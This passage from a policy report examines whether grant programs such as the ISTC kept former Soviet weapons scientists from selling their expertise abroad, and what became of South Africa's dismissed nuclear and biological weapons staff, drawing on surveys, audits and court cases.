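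Family ties and loyalty are much harder to separate, because both would keep an expert at home. Few Russians wanted to leave relatives and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for more money, and Schweitzer thought experts still at their institutes also felt loyal to Russia and to their colleagues. Yet the great majority of ordinary scientists also stayed in Russia, although moving to Germany or Israel would not have betrayed anyone. This suggests attachment to home, or the difficulty of finding work abroad, would have kept most weapons experts in the country even without patriotism.

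Some cases surely escaped notice. Pikayev and Wolfsthal wrote in 2001 that no concrete evidence of individual emigration had emerged. If the IAEA's dates are right, Danilenko had been working in Iran for about five years by then, and newspapers didn't name him for another ten. A mass exodus would have been hard to hide, so its absence is well established, but the record is much less reliable on short contracts and private advice.

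### Later alarms

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, officials feared that Saddam Hussein's weapons experts would go to Iran or Syria, so the State Department began a program to pay them for civilian work. One of the experts, Salih al-Sabawi, instead went to work for al-Qaeda in Iraq. The United States and Britain also tried to redirect Libyan weapons scientists after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his programs. Libya had fewer experts because it had relied heavily on A. Q. Khan's network for nuclear equipment.

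The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 raised the same fear about Syria's chemical weapons experts, many of whom had worked at the Scientific Studies and Research Center. Syria's situation was closer to Iraq's than to Russia's, because the government that had controlled the experts was gone and armed groups were active in the country. Assad's forces had also used chemical weapons on Syrians, so some of the experts had reason to fear prosecution and might flee even if offered a research grant.

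The Trump administration caused alarm in February 2025 when it dismissed employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal. Press reports put the number at more than 300, while the Energy Department said it was fewer than 50. Most American weapons designers work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so probably few of those dismissed knew how to design a bomb. The agency reversed most of the dismissals within days but had trouble reaching some of the people it wanted back because it had already shut off their e-mail accounts.

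## Grants to keep weapons scientists at home, and whether they worked

In November 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, the US Congress voted $500 million from the defense budget to help it secure its weapons and get through the winter. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, led the effort, so people usually call the law Nunn-Lugar. Of the total, $400 million was for moving, storing, guarding and destroying weapons, and $100 million was for transporting humanitarian aid (Alessi and Lehman 1998, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*).

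Very little of the weapons money went to people. The first American contribution to the ISTC in Moscow was $25 million, and Alessi and Lehman also mention $10 million for a sister center in Kyiv. Together these come to less than 9 percent of the total. According to Weiner, the United States spent more than $1.2 billion, or roughly $70 million a year, on keeping weapons expertise from spreading between 1991 and 2008.

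Programs to dismantle weapons were easier to defend in Congress than grants to scientists, because officials could count the missiles destroyed but not the physicists who would have gone to Iran without a grant. The National Research Council reported that some voters asked why the government was supporting Russian scientists when American laboratories were laying off their own. In Weiner's account, legislators never settled whether the aid was defense spending or charity to a former enemy, and policymakers often considered the programs for people the most expendable part of it.

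### From proposal to payday

The ISTC mainly worked on redirection, which means paying or helping weapons experts to do civilian research. Victor Alessi and Ronald Lehman, who both sat on its governing board, describe how it funded projects. Physicists at the Sarov weapons laboratory who wanted a grant, for example, would write a proposal, usually with several other institutes, and list each participating scientist's name, specialty and experience. They would first send it to a Russian government agency, which could refuse permission. This gave Russia control over what its experts worked on, but foreign governments still learned something from every approved proposal about the expertise of individual scientists at Sarov.

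ISTC staff then checked the science and the number of weapons experts, and sent the proposal to the governments on the board. In Washington, the State Department arranged three kinds of review. Advisers from the national laboratories judged the technical quality, officials from several departments decided whether the project fitted American policy, and reviewers looked for dual-use results, which have both civilian and military applications. Officials also ranked the good proposals because there was too little money to fund them all.

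The ISTC set no minimum share of weapons experts, but according to the National Research Council, the United States required in 1996 that 60 percent of a project's staff have weapons experience. Two years later, Alessi and Lehman described a looser rule. The United States would pay a project's whole cost only if most of its scientists were weapons experts, but would share the cost if they were a large minority. The other scientists were useful because a bomb designer moving into medical imaging, for example, needs colleagues who know the field.

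The board usually met three times a year and decided by consensus, although the former Soviet countries took no part in funding decisions. The average project received about $320,000 over 30 months. The ISTC signed an agreement with the scientists' institute that exempted grants and equipment from taxes and import duties and set terms for audits. It then paid the scientists directly into their bank accounts, so the money did not pass through an institute that might already owe them months of wages. Russia covered indirect costs such as housing, health benefits and institute upkeep.

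ISTC projects were heavily audited. ISTC staff audited 248 projects at 386 institutes in 2002, according to the ISTC's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). The US Defense Contract Audit Agency audited 36 projects, mostly with technical experts who could judge whether the team had done the work. One scientist told the National Research Council that the "ISTC is not corrupt!", unlike many institutions in Russia at the time.

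The pay stopped when a project ended, unless the team won another grant. Japan funded one project to look for warning signs of earthquakes on the Kamchatka peninsula, in Russia's far east. It ran for six years, and the research then continued under a new project number, according to the ISTC.

Ukraine was reluctant to join a center based in Moscow, so it got its own, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, with the same purpose and a smaller budget. By the end of 2006, about 17,300 people had worked on its projects, compared with about 67,700 at the ISTC.

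### About $1,500 a year

In 2002 the ISTC paid $39,018,234 to 25,857 people, an average of $1,509 each. (Another pair of figures in circulation for that year, $42.5 million and 26,500 people, gives about $1,600, but the center's own report does not support it.) The annual reports allow the same calculation for other years:

| Year | Paid to participants | Participants | Average per participant | Average per full-time year |
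|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $29.9 million | 22,704 | $1,317 | $4,970 |
| 2002 | $39.0 million | 25,857 | $1,509 | $5,070 |
| 2003 | $46.9 million | 27,684 | $1,695 | $5,180 |
| 2004 | $47.3 million | 27,104 | $1,745 | $5,250 |
| 2005 | $43.9 million | 24,984 | $1,757 | – |

The last column is higher because few participants worked on ISTC projects all year. The center counted anyone it had paid for at least one day, and participants averaged 65 days in 2002, or about 30 percent of a working year. According to the ISTC's *Annual Report 2003* (2003), 8,119 people worked 25 days or less that year, and only 1,564 worked about 200 days or more.

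In 2002, project work paid about $23 a day, or some $420 for a full month, compared with an average monthly wage of $233 in the Russian nuclear industry. Spread over twelve months, however, the average participant's project pay came to only $126 a month, which usefully supplemented a salary but was too little to replace one.

Salaries were also only about half the cost. The ISTC reported total spending of $61.6 million in 2001, including equipment, travel and administration. That was about $2,700 per participant, or $10,200 for each full-time year of work. The center was still cheap by the standards of weapons programs. The United States was spending about $4.5 billion a year, more than seventy times as much, on stockpile stewardship at its own weapons laboratories.

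### Whom the grants reached

A National Research Council committee reviewed the ISTC's first two years, visiting 13 institutes and meeting about 100 scientists. It concluded in 1996 that the center had met its primary objective of offering weapons experts civilian work, and that the research was good. But it found that the center had only limited success in helping Russia move to a market economy.

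By March 1996 the ISTC had paid about 12,500 people. Its importance varied widely between institutes. At Sarov, a laboratory with roughly 20,000 employees, about 50 projects supported about 1,200 scientists for half their time. ISTC grants made up 10 percent of the budget of the Institute for Applied Microbiology, but less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research center in Moscow.

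This was far too little to end the wage crisis. In October 1996, two and a half years after the ISTC opened, Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself. According to Weiner, Nechai's staff had gone five months without pay, and he wrote in his suicide note that shame was part of the reason.

The National Research Council's committee visited laboratories and questioned researchers, so it could establish that the projects were real and that the money arrived. It could not establish that grants kept anyone from leaving, because it had no comparison group and the people it interviewed had a strong interest in the grants continuing. It thought the ISTC could reduce the incentive to sell knowledge but could not stop determined espionage, and that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could do damage without emigrating.

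### Willingness to work for Iran or North Korea

Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Livermore laboratory and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, compared scientists with and without grants. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that one-fifth of them would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, which the paper called rogue states.

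Half the sample had received a Western grant. Twelve percent of these scientists would consider such a move, against 25 percent of those without a Western grant, Ball said in a 2004 lecture at the Kennan Institute, an American center for research on Russia. Grants from Russian sources made no such difference. (The figures do not quite fit together, since two equal groups at 12 and 25 percent should average 18.5 percent and Ball gave the overall figure as 21. Perhaps some people skipped a question.)

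The difference in willingness, 25 percent against 12, may not be due to Western grants, because the scientists who won them were different to begin with. Western reviewers had picked them, presumably for good research and often for foreign contacts, and a scientist with a good record and friends in Germany has better options than working for North Korea. If the grants did cause the difference, they would roughly halve the second link in the leakage chain, and with it the total risk.

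The result for Russian grants helps a little with this problem. Winners of Russian grants had also beaten competitors, yet they were no less willing to leave, which suggests that talent alone doesn't explain the difference. Money alone doesn't explain it well either, unless the Russian grants were much smaller. The most likely remaining explanations are that contact with foreign colleagues, which a grant can provide, made scientists less willing to leave, and that the kind of scientist who seeks such contact was less willing to begin with.

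A better comparison would be between grant winners and people who had applied for Western grants and been refused, since both groups wanted the money and knew how to apply. But only 12 percent of the sample, about 70 people, had been refused, so the margin of error on their willingness would be about 10 percentage points either way. Ball's published percentages also combine the refused applicants with the much larger group who had never applied.

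The question was whether the scientists would consider working in their own field in one of these countries, so a chemist who imagined teaching at a university in Damascus could truthfully say yes. The answers may also be biased in either direction. A grant recipient might hide his interest in Iran from researchers with American connections, especially since the State Department's ISTC program was paying for the survey. Someone who understood that fear of a brain drain kept the grants coming might exaggerate it.

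The survey also left out the nuclear weapons experts who worried Washington most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so nobody from the laboratories at Sarov or Snezhinsk took part. Respondents elsewhere who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues. That makes it somewhat safer to apply the findings to nuclear weapons experts, though they lived under much stricter controls.

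Older scientists were also less willing to leave, and *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper based on the same survey, found younger ones more likely to put individual interests ahead of social responsibility. A program that favors experienced weapons experts will therefore pay many people who were unlikely to leave, though it may still be right to pay them because they know the most.

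### What a $500 grant did

Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, avoided much of the selection problem by studying the International Science Foundation's $500 emergency grants of 1993, funded by the financier George Soros. Applicants qualified without any committee review of their work if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 and met a few simple conditions on income and time abroad.

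This rule created a natural experiment. Two physicists in Moscow might each have published two papers in 1992 and one a few years earlier. If one's earlier paper appeared in 1988 and the other's in 1987, only the first qualified for a grant. The two are otherwise so similar that any later difference between them probably comes from the grant.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and Ganguli's publication records were imperfect, so scientists just over the line were only about 15 percentage points more likely to have received a grant than those just below it. She had to scale up the differences accordingly. Scientists just over the line went on to publish about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. If the extra 15 percent who got grants produced all of that increase, each grant was responsible for roughly 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or a little over 2.6 papers. Her more careful statistical estimates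 were these:

| Outcome | Just below the line | Estimated effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

Ganguli estimates that Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. The grants persuaded many people outside Moscow to remain in science, but had no such effect in Moscow, where there were more jobs in business and more foreign donors. This is what one would expect if scientists' other options matter, since $500 is more likely to sway someone who has few alternatives. The version published in an economics journal, Ganguli (2017), also found that the grants more than doubled publications at the margin and kept scientists in research.

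The evidence that the grants reduced brain drain is much weaker. Across the whole sample, they had no significant effect on emigration. In Moscow they seem to have cut it by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing, but that estimate is shaky because it involves dividing by 0.15, which magnifies random error nearly sevenfold. When Ganguli used a simpler comparison of scientists within a year of the line, the effect was not significant. A second grant, of $1,000 for the research teams of leading scientists, may have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably by supporting the research that made them attractive to foreign employers.

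Publications are also an imperfect way to follow people. Ganguli counted someone as having left science if he stopped publishing, and as having emigrated if he published from a foreign address. She therefore could not have distinguished a scientist who joined a secret weapons program in Iran from one who opened a shop in Novosibirsk. Her subjects were mainly civilian researchers with modest publication records, who could publish freely, unlike most of the staff at Sarov.

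Still, this is the best causal evidence available. It supports the claim that small sums can keep scientists at work during a crisis, which is narrower than the claim the ISTC's defenders usually made. It is much less certain that such sums also keep weapons experts away from foreign buyers. The Soros foundation took only four months from announcing the grants to paying them, and it did not monitor the recipients' research. When the need was greatest, the ISTC took 16 months from the signing of its agreement to its first board meeting.

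### Did the aid help Russia make weapons?

The most persistent complaint in Congress was that American money supported Russian weapons work. In 1995 the General Accounting Office reported that the ISTC had made a good start, but that most of the scientists still worked at weapons institutes and the grants did not cover all their time, so they might be designing weapons the rest of the time. Newspapers that had seen a draft went further, and one ran a headline saying that Russia was using Pentagon funds to build new nuclear weapons.

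ISTC officials replied that they aimed to make experts less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, and had never meant to stop all weapons work in Russia. The National Research Council found no evidence that ISTC money had supported military research. It considered part-time grants desirable, partly because they encouraged openness and foreign collaboration.

Part-time work had another advantage, which the Council did not mention. A physicist who stayed at Sarov remained under its secrecy and travel rules, but the Snezhinsk experts who left for a private company in Moscow did not. If the danger is that experts will sell their knowledge to foreign buyers, keeping them at a weapons institute with some civilian work is better than helping them leave.

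The argument that the grants subsidized Russian weapons work is harder to answer. An institute could let the ISTC pay a designer for half the week and spend the savings on weapons, and no audit of the ISTC project would reveal it. This was probably a small problem in the mid-1990s, because many institutes were not paying their staff properly and had little to save. But the grants helped keep experienced teams together, and some of those teams were still there when Russia could again afford weapons work. Stockpile stewardship did much the same for the American laboratories, on a far larger scale. The United States paid to preserve its former rival's expertise because it was more worried that the scientists would sell it to others.

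Some projects were also close to weapons research. In 2005 the ISTC described an American-funded project at Sarov on liner implosion, in which a powerful electric current collapses a metal shell. Weapons designers use such experiments to study how materials behave under extreme pressure. The same program included three joint experiments with Los Alamos on how metals fail under shock. The European Union paid for a project in Kyrgyzstan on new underwater explosives.

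Russia's bomb designers probably learned little new about bombs from the Sarov project, and the Americans could see what they were doing. A bigger worry is that such work keeps weapons skills in practice and gives them a respectable civilian use, like Danilenko's industrial diamonds. Reviewers could have avoided this problem by insisting on work far removed from weapons, but the experts would then have been beginners, and the research would have been worse.

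### How long the grants should last

Nobody ever settled when the ISTC's job would be done. The National Research Council acknowledged that one or two years of support would not change a career, and described the grants as a bridge. It then asked how long the support would have to last and what it would lead to.

Most weapons experts had little civilian work to move into. Russian industry did little research and had no capital to develop new products, and many scientists had never learned to find out what customers wanted. A few did well. The Council described a researcher in Moscow who had started a company inside his institute to make laser measuring instruments, received more orders than he could accept, and was setting up a German subsidiary. It noted that he was probably exceptional.

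The ISTC began its Partner Program in 1997 to end its dependence on governments. Companies such as 3M and Dow Chemical could commission research through the center and avoid Russian taxes. In 2002, partners supplied $40.8 million of the $84.6 million in new project funding, but these partners included government bodies such as the US Department of Energy as well as companies. By 2005, partner funding had fallen to $21.5 million.

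Announcing an end date for grants does not ensure that anyone will replace them. Soros always intended his foundation as a stopgap until other donors took over, and after about three years he began to scale it back. But Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that the others had not followed with more permanent grants.

Weiner, a political scientist who studied four American programs for former Soviet weapons experts, instead blames the lack of permanent jobs on the State, Defense and Energy departments, which each defined the task and measured success in ways that suited their own needs. (The Energy Department's programs tried to create jobs, partly in the closed cities.) She also blames Congress, where the argument over whether the programs were security or charity led to conditions that made the work harder and left officials worrying about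 further conditions. She argues that the United States would have fallen short even with full Russian cooperation, a much larger budget and agreement in Congress.

The ISTC's statistics lend some support to her view. Its annual reports list the number of people it paid, even for a single day, among each year's accomplishments. That number is easy to collect and appeals to legislators, but it does not show how many recipients could have stopped applying for grants. The number of weapons experts who had found permanent civilian jobs would have been much smaller, and reporting it instead might have led to a smaller budget.

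Alessi and Lehman put more of the blame on funding. In 1998 they praised how the State Department managed the program but complained that the department had not budgeted for it properly, since every dollar for Russian scientists came at the expense of embassies and diplomats. As board members, they had an obvious interest in a larger budget. But their complaint partly overlaps with Weiner's, because a department that puts embassies first is following its institutional interests.

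Weiner's claim about what would have happened with more money and cooperation is harder to accept. In the 1990s Russia had almost no private industry able to hire weapons experts, and no reform of the State Department would have changed that. She does credit the programs with bringing the two governments closer together than they would otherwise have come, and says that for some institutes American money in the early 1990s was "the difference between life and death". Keeping those institutes alive matters more for proliferation. If the danger was greatest in a few desperate years, temporary pay may have been most of what was needed, even though it led to few careers.

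### Russia leaves

In August 2010, President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC. By then the center had awarded more than $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. About 76,000 scientists had taken part, most of them Russian.

Russian officials considered the job finished. Most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died, and the state was spending more on research than it had in the 1990s. The atomic energy ministry, which had provided the ISTC's first offices, had become Rosatom, a state corporation that competed with companies from the donor countries to sell reactors abroad. Security officials had also long suspected the center of providing cover for military and commercial spying. Several institute directors had already told the National Research Council in the 1990s that foreigners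 were using the grants to take Russia's best ideas.

The espionage charge had some basis, since proposals named weapons experts and described their skills, and foreign auditors visited their institutes. The donors saw this openness as a benefit because it let them know what the experts were doing. A government can accept such an arrangement more easily when it cannot pay its scientists itself.

Russian scientists strongly supported the ISTC but could not save it. In the Soviet Union, leading physicists had enough influence to help persuade their government to sign the 1963 test ban. By 2010, veterans of the security services held much more power, and the scientists were not used to appealing to the public. They had as much reason to defend their funding as the American laboratory directors did, but the Kremlin did not need their approval.

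The announcement left the future of 342 projects uncertain for nine months. In June 2011 Russia agreed to let all approved projects finish before it gave formal notice, and said it would leave by 2015. The ISTC then moved its headquarters to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. Its remaining members signed a new agreement there in December 2015 that allowed it to continue without Russia.

The ISTC still brings scientists together for research, but in 2025–26 much of its work consists of training and of projects on the safety and security of nuclear, biological and chemical materials, some of them in countries that were never part of the Soviet Union. The Ukrainian center remains in Kyiv and has continued to support scientists through the war with Russia. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, one of the Ukrainian center's founders, to withdraw from it and 65 other international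 organizations.

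## What became of South Africa's nuclear weapons engineers

South Africa was dismissing its nuclear weapons engineers while Western governments were setting up the ISTC to pay Russian weapons experts. No foreign government offered the South Africans a similar scheme. They got the same severance terms as other workers in the state arms industry, and anyone who did not get another state job had to find work on their own.

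### Four years of winding down

President de Klerk halted the program in September 1989, but its staff still had to take the bombs apart. Between July 1990 and September 1991 they removed the enriched uranium, melted it down and sent it at night to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state's civilian nuclear body.

*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that De Klerk chose the slower of two methods of dismantling the country's bombs. The team took apart one complete bomb at a time, which left South Africa with a deterrent until the last one was gone. Destroying half of every bomb first would have disarmed the country quickly. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist who audited the work, thought the slower pace would also help the staff get used to the decision to disarm.

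The staff then destroyed the components. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, they had also shredded most of the classified documents by 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about the program. A departing engineer who had kept no copies could take only what he remembered.

Managers hoped that commercial work would save the jobs. The program had just spent 36 million rand (about $10 million) on new laboratories, called Advena, and improvements to the older plant. Denel, a new state-owned arms company, took Advena over in April 1992, but the commercial work failed and the site closed in 1993. The Institute for Science and International Security was still describing a reduced commercial operation there in May 1994, so some of the work may have lasted longer. Other arms plants could not easily absorb the staff, because the government was cutting defense spending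 and the state arms company, Armscor, had been shedding thousands of workers since 1989.

Advena made its first large layoffs (called retrenchments in South Africa) in 1991 and its last in 1993. Until April 1992, laid-off staff received one week's pay for each completed year of service, and the last group received two weeks' pay per year, up to a limit of six months' salary. Someone with the average seven and a half years of service therefore left with about 7 weeks' pay under the earlier terms or 14 under the later ones. Those who became unemployed were out of work for a median of six months.

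### Where the staff went

Most of what is known about these people comes from the Pretoria study, *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel*. In March 2004 its author, André Buys, sent a questionnaire to 272 former staff. It reached 258 of them, and 125 replied. He excluded seven who had joined too late to have worked on nuclear explosives, which left 118.

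Of these, 38 percent had been retrenched, 31 percent had transferred to other posts in the same state group, 27 percent had resigned, and the rest had retired. But the survey covered everyone since the early 1970s, including people who had left long before the program ended. About 67 of the respondents were on the staff in 1989 or joined later, and about 45 were retrenched. So for those still there at the end, the chance of dismissal was closer to two in three.

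Immediately after leaving, 35 percent of all respondents joined another firm and 26 percent became unemployed. Of the 31 who became unemployed, 71 percent had work within a year and 84 percent within two years. Four people were still unemployed after four years, and one reported being unemployed for 150 months.

Income fell for 44 percent of respondents, depending heavily on what they did next:

| First step after leaving | Income rose | Unchanged | Income fell |
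|---|---|---|---|
| Joined another firm | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| Transferred within the state group | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| Unemployed, retired or self-employed | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| All | 22% | 34% | 44% |

Finding similar work did not reliably protect people's pay. Among those whose new job was directly related to the old one, 39 percent took a pay cut, compared with 29 percent of those whose new job was only somewhat related. Only 15.6 percent of the retrenched staff retrained, some of them with an estate agency or a computer company.

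Buys also asked how people felt about the end of the program, and let them choose more than one answer. Sixty-six percent felt a loss and found it hard to return to ordinary work, while 51 percent were glad the program had ended, so at least 17 percent felt both. Only 14 percent thought South Africa should have kept its nuclear weapons, and 6 percent said it had been just a job. Pride in the work evidently did not stop people from accepting its end. But they answered fifteen years after the halt, under a democratic government that had made disarmament a point of national pride, so some may have changed their minds or kept quiet.

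The study's finding on dissatisfaction is weaker than it looks. It classes 71 percent of the retrenched staff as "very dissatisfied", compared with 19 percent of those who resigned and 22 percent of those who transferred. (The printed counts do not add up, but the percentages fit the group totals.) Buys calculated satisfaction by giving each of seven answers a number and multiplying the numbers together, rather than asking people directly how satisfied they were. Anything below 0.5 counted as very dissatisfied. An engineer whose income fell (0.5), who thought his severance package unfair (0.5) and who felt a sense of loss (0.8) would score 0.2 if his other answers were neutral. Only retrenched people could lose points for an unfair package, and they were also the most likely to be unemployed, so their scores were bound to come out low.

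Forty-eight percent of the retrenched staff called their packages unfair, which is a more direct sign of anger. But only 8.5 percent of all respondents, about ten people, said they had left with a grudge. Their complaints included broken promises of promotion and commercial projects that managers had stopped too early.

### How far to trust the survey

The people who mattered most for proliferation were the least likely to answer the survey. Replying was voluntary, and Buys's list contained only one overseas address. Respondents named nine former colleagues who had worked abroad, six of whom were not in the sample. Counting those six, about 16 percent had worked overseas at some point, but others may have gone unnamed.

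Buys had also been part of the program. According to the CV in his appendix, he joined the Atomic Energy Board in 1971, became manager of the weapons plant in 1981 and was Armscor's general manager for planning from 1990 to 1998, the period of the retrenchments. He promised confidentiality, but each form carried a reference number that he could match to a name, so anyone who had taken a job with a foreign weapons program would have had to admit it to a former boss.

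His past also helped him, since an outsider could hardly have compiled nearly 300 names from a top-secret program or persuaded almost half of those people to reply. He concludes that the staff had a good case for special compensation, so he is not simply defending his old employer.

It is also uncertain how many people the survey should have covered. Buys estimates that about 400 people worked directly in the program over its whole life, while Barletta and Ellington give 400 at its height and about 1,000 in total. The larger figures probably include people Buys deliberately left out, such as those who enriched the uranium.

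### High risk, no known leak

Buys's risk model was a diagram of causes that could lead to a transfer of secrets, and he used the survey to rate each cause as low, medium or high risk. He judged the overall risk "moderate to high", mainly because of hardship after layoffs and confused instructions about secrecy. To his surprise, he knew of no former weapons staff who had done anything of proliferation concern.

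The model gives no probabilities, so the absence of known leaks does not refute it. With only 400 people, there might easily be no leak even if the risk per person were well above normal. But the absence of known leaks does suggest that hardship alone was not enough to cause one. The study concentrates on one link in the leakage chain, willingness to sell, but its most useful figure is about buyers. Only four respondents, or 3.4 percent, had received a nuclear or arms-related job offer from outside South Africa. If the same was true of all 400, about 14 people would have received offers, some of which may have come from respectable employers. One person said he had not reported the approach at the time, and another respondent knew of someone who "had a contact in Syria".

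Buys suggests several other restraints. The staff had passed strict security checks, and most had no sympathy for the states or groups likely to want a bomb. Each person learned only what their job required. In the early 1980s, only about 20 people built the weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. From 1993, South African law made it a crime for citizens to help develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

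The weapon's design probably mattered too. South Africa built a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. This is the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, and for most countries the enriched uranium is harder to get than the design. Anyone without enriched uranium would have gained little by hiring an Advena engineer.

For future closures, Buys recommends clear secrecy rules and larger severance payments, along with a contract in which each person promises never to work on nuclear weapons again. He says the money should compensate people for lost income, since the state should not pay them to obey the law. The contract would have cleared up the confusion about secrecy, but it probably would not stop someone already prepared to break the law.

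### The sixteen who threatened to sell

The dispute behind the 1994 threat began over money the government had given Advena to wind up the program. Many of the staff believed that part of it was meant for their severance, but Advena spent the money on dismantling and conversion. A group of former employees took Denel to court, claiming unfair labor practices.

The 16 who made the threat in March 1994 wanted more than $1 million, or at least $62,500 each. According to South African press reports cited by the Defense Intelligence Agency, they also threatened to name the foreign suppliers of the program's specialized equipment. They reportedly said they would build bombs for anyone who guaranteed their salaries.

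Armscor obtained a court injunction barring the engineers from revealing sensitive information and threatened to prosecute them under the secrecy laws. The engineers dropped their own threats, and little more happened publicly. It is unclear whether they got any more money. One survey respondent complained that Armscor had later settled with other weapons staff, but he did not say which ones.

Some of the 16 later told Buys in private interviews that the threat had been a bluff to help their negotiations. Their behavior fits this explanation, although they also had reason to lie, especially to a former Armscor manager, since the alternative was to admit that they had seriously considered a crime. Someone who really wanted to sell bomb secrets would have approached a buyer quietly, because a public announcement alerts the police. The threat to expose suppliers could also embarrass the government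 and its trading partners without any foreign buyer, a few weeks before the country's first democratic election.

If the threat was a bluff, the 16 were using the fear of proliferation to bargain with their former employer, which is much more like the weapons laboratories' lobbying than Khan's smuggling. Such threats are also hard for a government to handle, because paying would encourage other dismissed experts to make them, and refusing could lead people who were bluffing to follow through. Armscor avoided part of the problem by going to court, but a more generous package in 1993 might have prevented the dispute.

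### The suppliers who served Pakistan and Libya

South African nuclear expertise did reach other countries' weapons programs through A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. But the best-documented route started in the country's uranium enrichment work, which Buys left out of his survey.

Johan Meyer worked for the Uranium Enrichment Corporation, the state company that built South Africa's enrichment plants, until he resigned in 1980. He then started his own business and sold the plants their process piping. According to Buys, he later became involved with the Khan network, along with the German Gerhard Wisser and the Swiss Daniel Geiges. Wisser and Geiges had long been associated with Krisch Engineering, which a state witness said had imported equipment for South Africa's nuclear program in the 1980s.

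Krisch, a firm in South Africa, supplied nuclear equipment to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. Between 1999 and 2003, Krisch and another firm there, Tradefin Engineering, supplied Libya with gas centrifuge equipment for enriching uranium. South Africa successfully prosecuted some of the people involved, while others cooperated to avoid or reduce their punishment.

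The closure of the weapons program cannot explain the sales to Pakistan, which began three years before the halt, but it might have contributed to the Libyan deal. By then South Africa had shut both its enrichment plants, so firms that had built their business on supplying them had lost an important customer. The Atomic Energy Corporation's workforce had fallen from 8,200 to 2,900 by April 1994, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Still, because these men ran businesses, a $1,500 research grant would have meant little to them.

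Unlike an unemployed weapons engineer, they also owned or managed companies that could make or import equipment, and they knew how to buy it despite international sanctions because they had done so for their own government. Khan's network supplied the centrifuge designs, and the South Africans contributed industrial capacity. Export inspectors were therefore better placed to catch them than an agency that monitored former scientists.

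Conversion may have created another risk. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that in 1993 the old weapons plant was making samarium-cobalt magnets of a size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. He thinks this may have directly benefited Khan's network. Kelley knew the plant well because he had visited as an international inspector and was the only member of his team cleared to examine the weapon designs. But he raises this only as a possibility, and he was writing 27 years later, after the inspectors' agency had lost most of its daily records. Albright (1993), in *A curious conversion*, had already considered whether Advena's commercial products could help another country's weapons program, and recommended monitoring them.

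### Project Coast

South Africa also had a secret chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, which the army ran through front companies from the early 1980s. The government wound it down between 1990 and the mid-1990s. A biologist from the program could keep a live culture in a freezer and grow more of it, but the nuclear engineers could not keep enriched uranium, which was under guard and international inspection.

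Wouter Basson, a military doctor, directed the project. After the armed forces retired him in 1993, he made several trips to Libya, ostensibly on business for employers that included Transnet, the state transport company. American and British officials feared that he was helping Libya with chemical or biological weapons, though no public evidence shows that he did. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government rehired him as a military doctor, reportedly to keep watch on him.

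This was a cheap version of what the ISTC did in Russia, since paying the expert a salary also let the government know where he was. But it gave a state job to a man many South Africans wanted in prison. He was soon on trial for murder, fraud and drug offenses, and a court acquitted him in 2002. A government that ends an abusive program may be unable to both punish its experts and employ them to keep track of them.

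Daan Goosen, a veterinarian who had been the first head of Coast's main biological laboratory, went further and offered the American government a collection of bacterial strains from the program in 2002, according to the Washington Post. He wanted $5 million and permission to settle in the United States with up to 19 relatives and colleagues. As proof, his intermediaries delivered a genetically modified bacterium to the FBI in a toothpaste tube. The FBI turned down the deal, and South African authorities learned of it.

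Goosen fits the feared case of a former weapons expert who needs money and has something to sell better than anyone in the nuclear program. He still had dangerous material years after the project closed, so collecting cultures and documents when people left would have done more good than a promise of secrecy. But he offered the strains to a government that wanted them off the market, just as the 16 had made their demands of the employer that wanted their silence. In both cases the sellers first approached someone who would pay to prevent proliferation. That is less alarming than approaching Libya, though a seller who is turned away still has what he offered and could take it to another buyer.

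### Ordinary emigration

Cirincione (2004), in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade*, mentioned reports that some South African scientists were working in Middle Eastern countries, and counted former nuclear weapons and missile staff as a proliferation risk. He did not say who the scientists were or what they were working on. Buys found no leak, but his survey was most likely to miss people working abroad, like the scientists in these reports, so his result is not conclusive.

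A later closure led far more people to emigrate. In 2010 South Africa canceled the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, a civilian power project that had cost more than 9 billion rand. Thousands of specialists left, according to Semafor's *South Africa hunts for nuclear talent abroad as new reactor plans advance* (2026). Many went to the United Arab Emirates, which was building its Barakah nuclear power plant, and others joined American start-ups such as X-energy. They had nuclear skills and little work at home, but they were mostly reactor engineers, so their choices are only a rough guide to what bomb designers would do.

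South Africa now wants some of them back. It plans 5,200 megawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2039, and in April 2026 the head of its nuclear regulator told parliament that her 168 staff were not enough for the expanded program. The government is looking abroad for reactor operators, safety specialists and engineering consultants, including South Africans in the Emirates.

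## Moving defense workers and closed cities to civilian work

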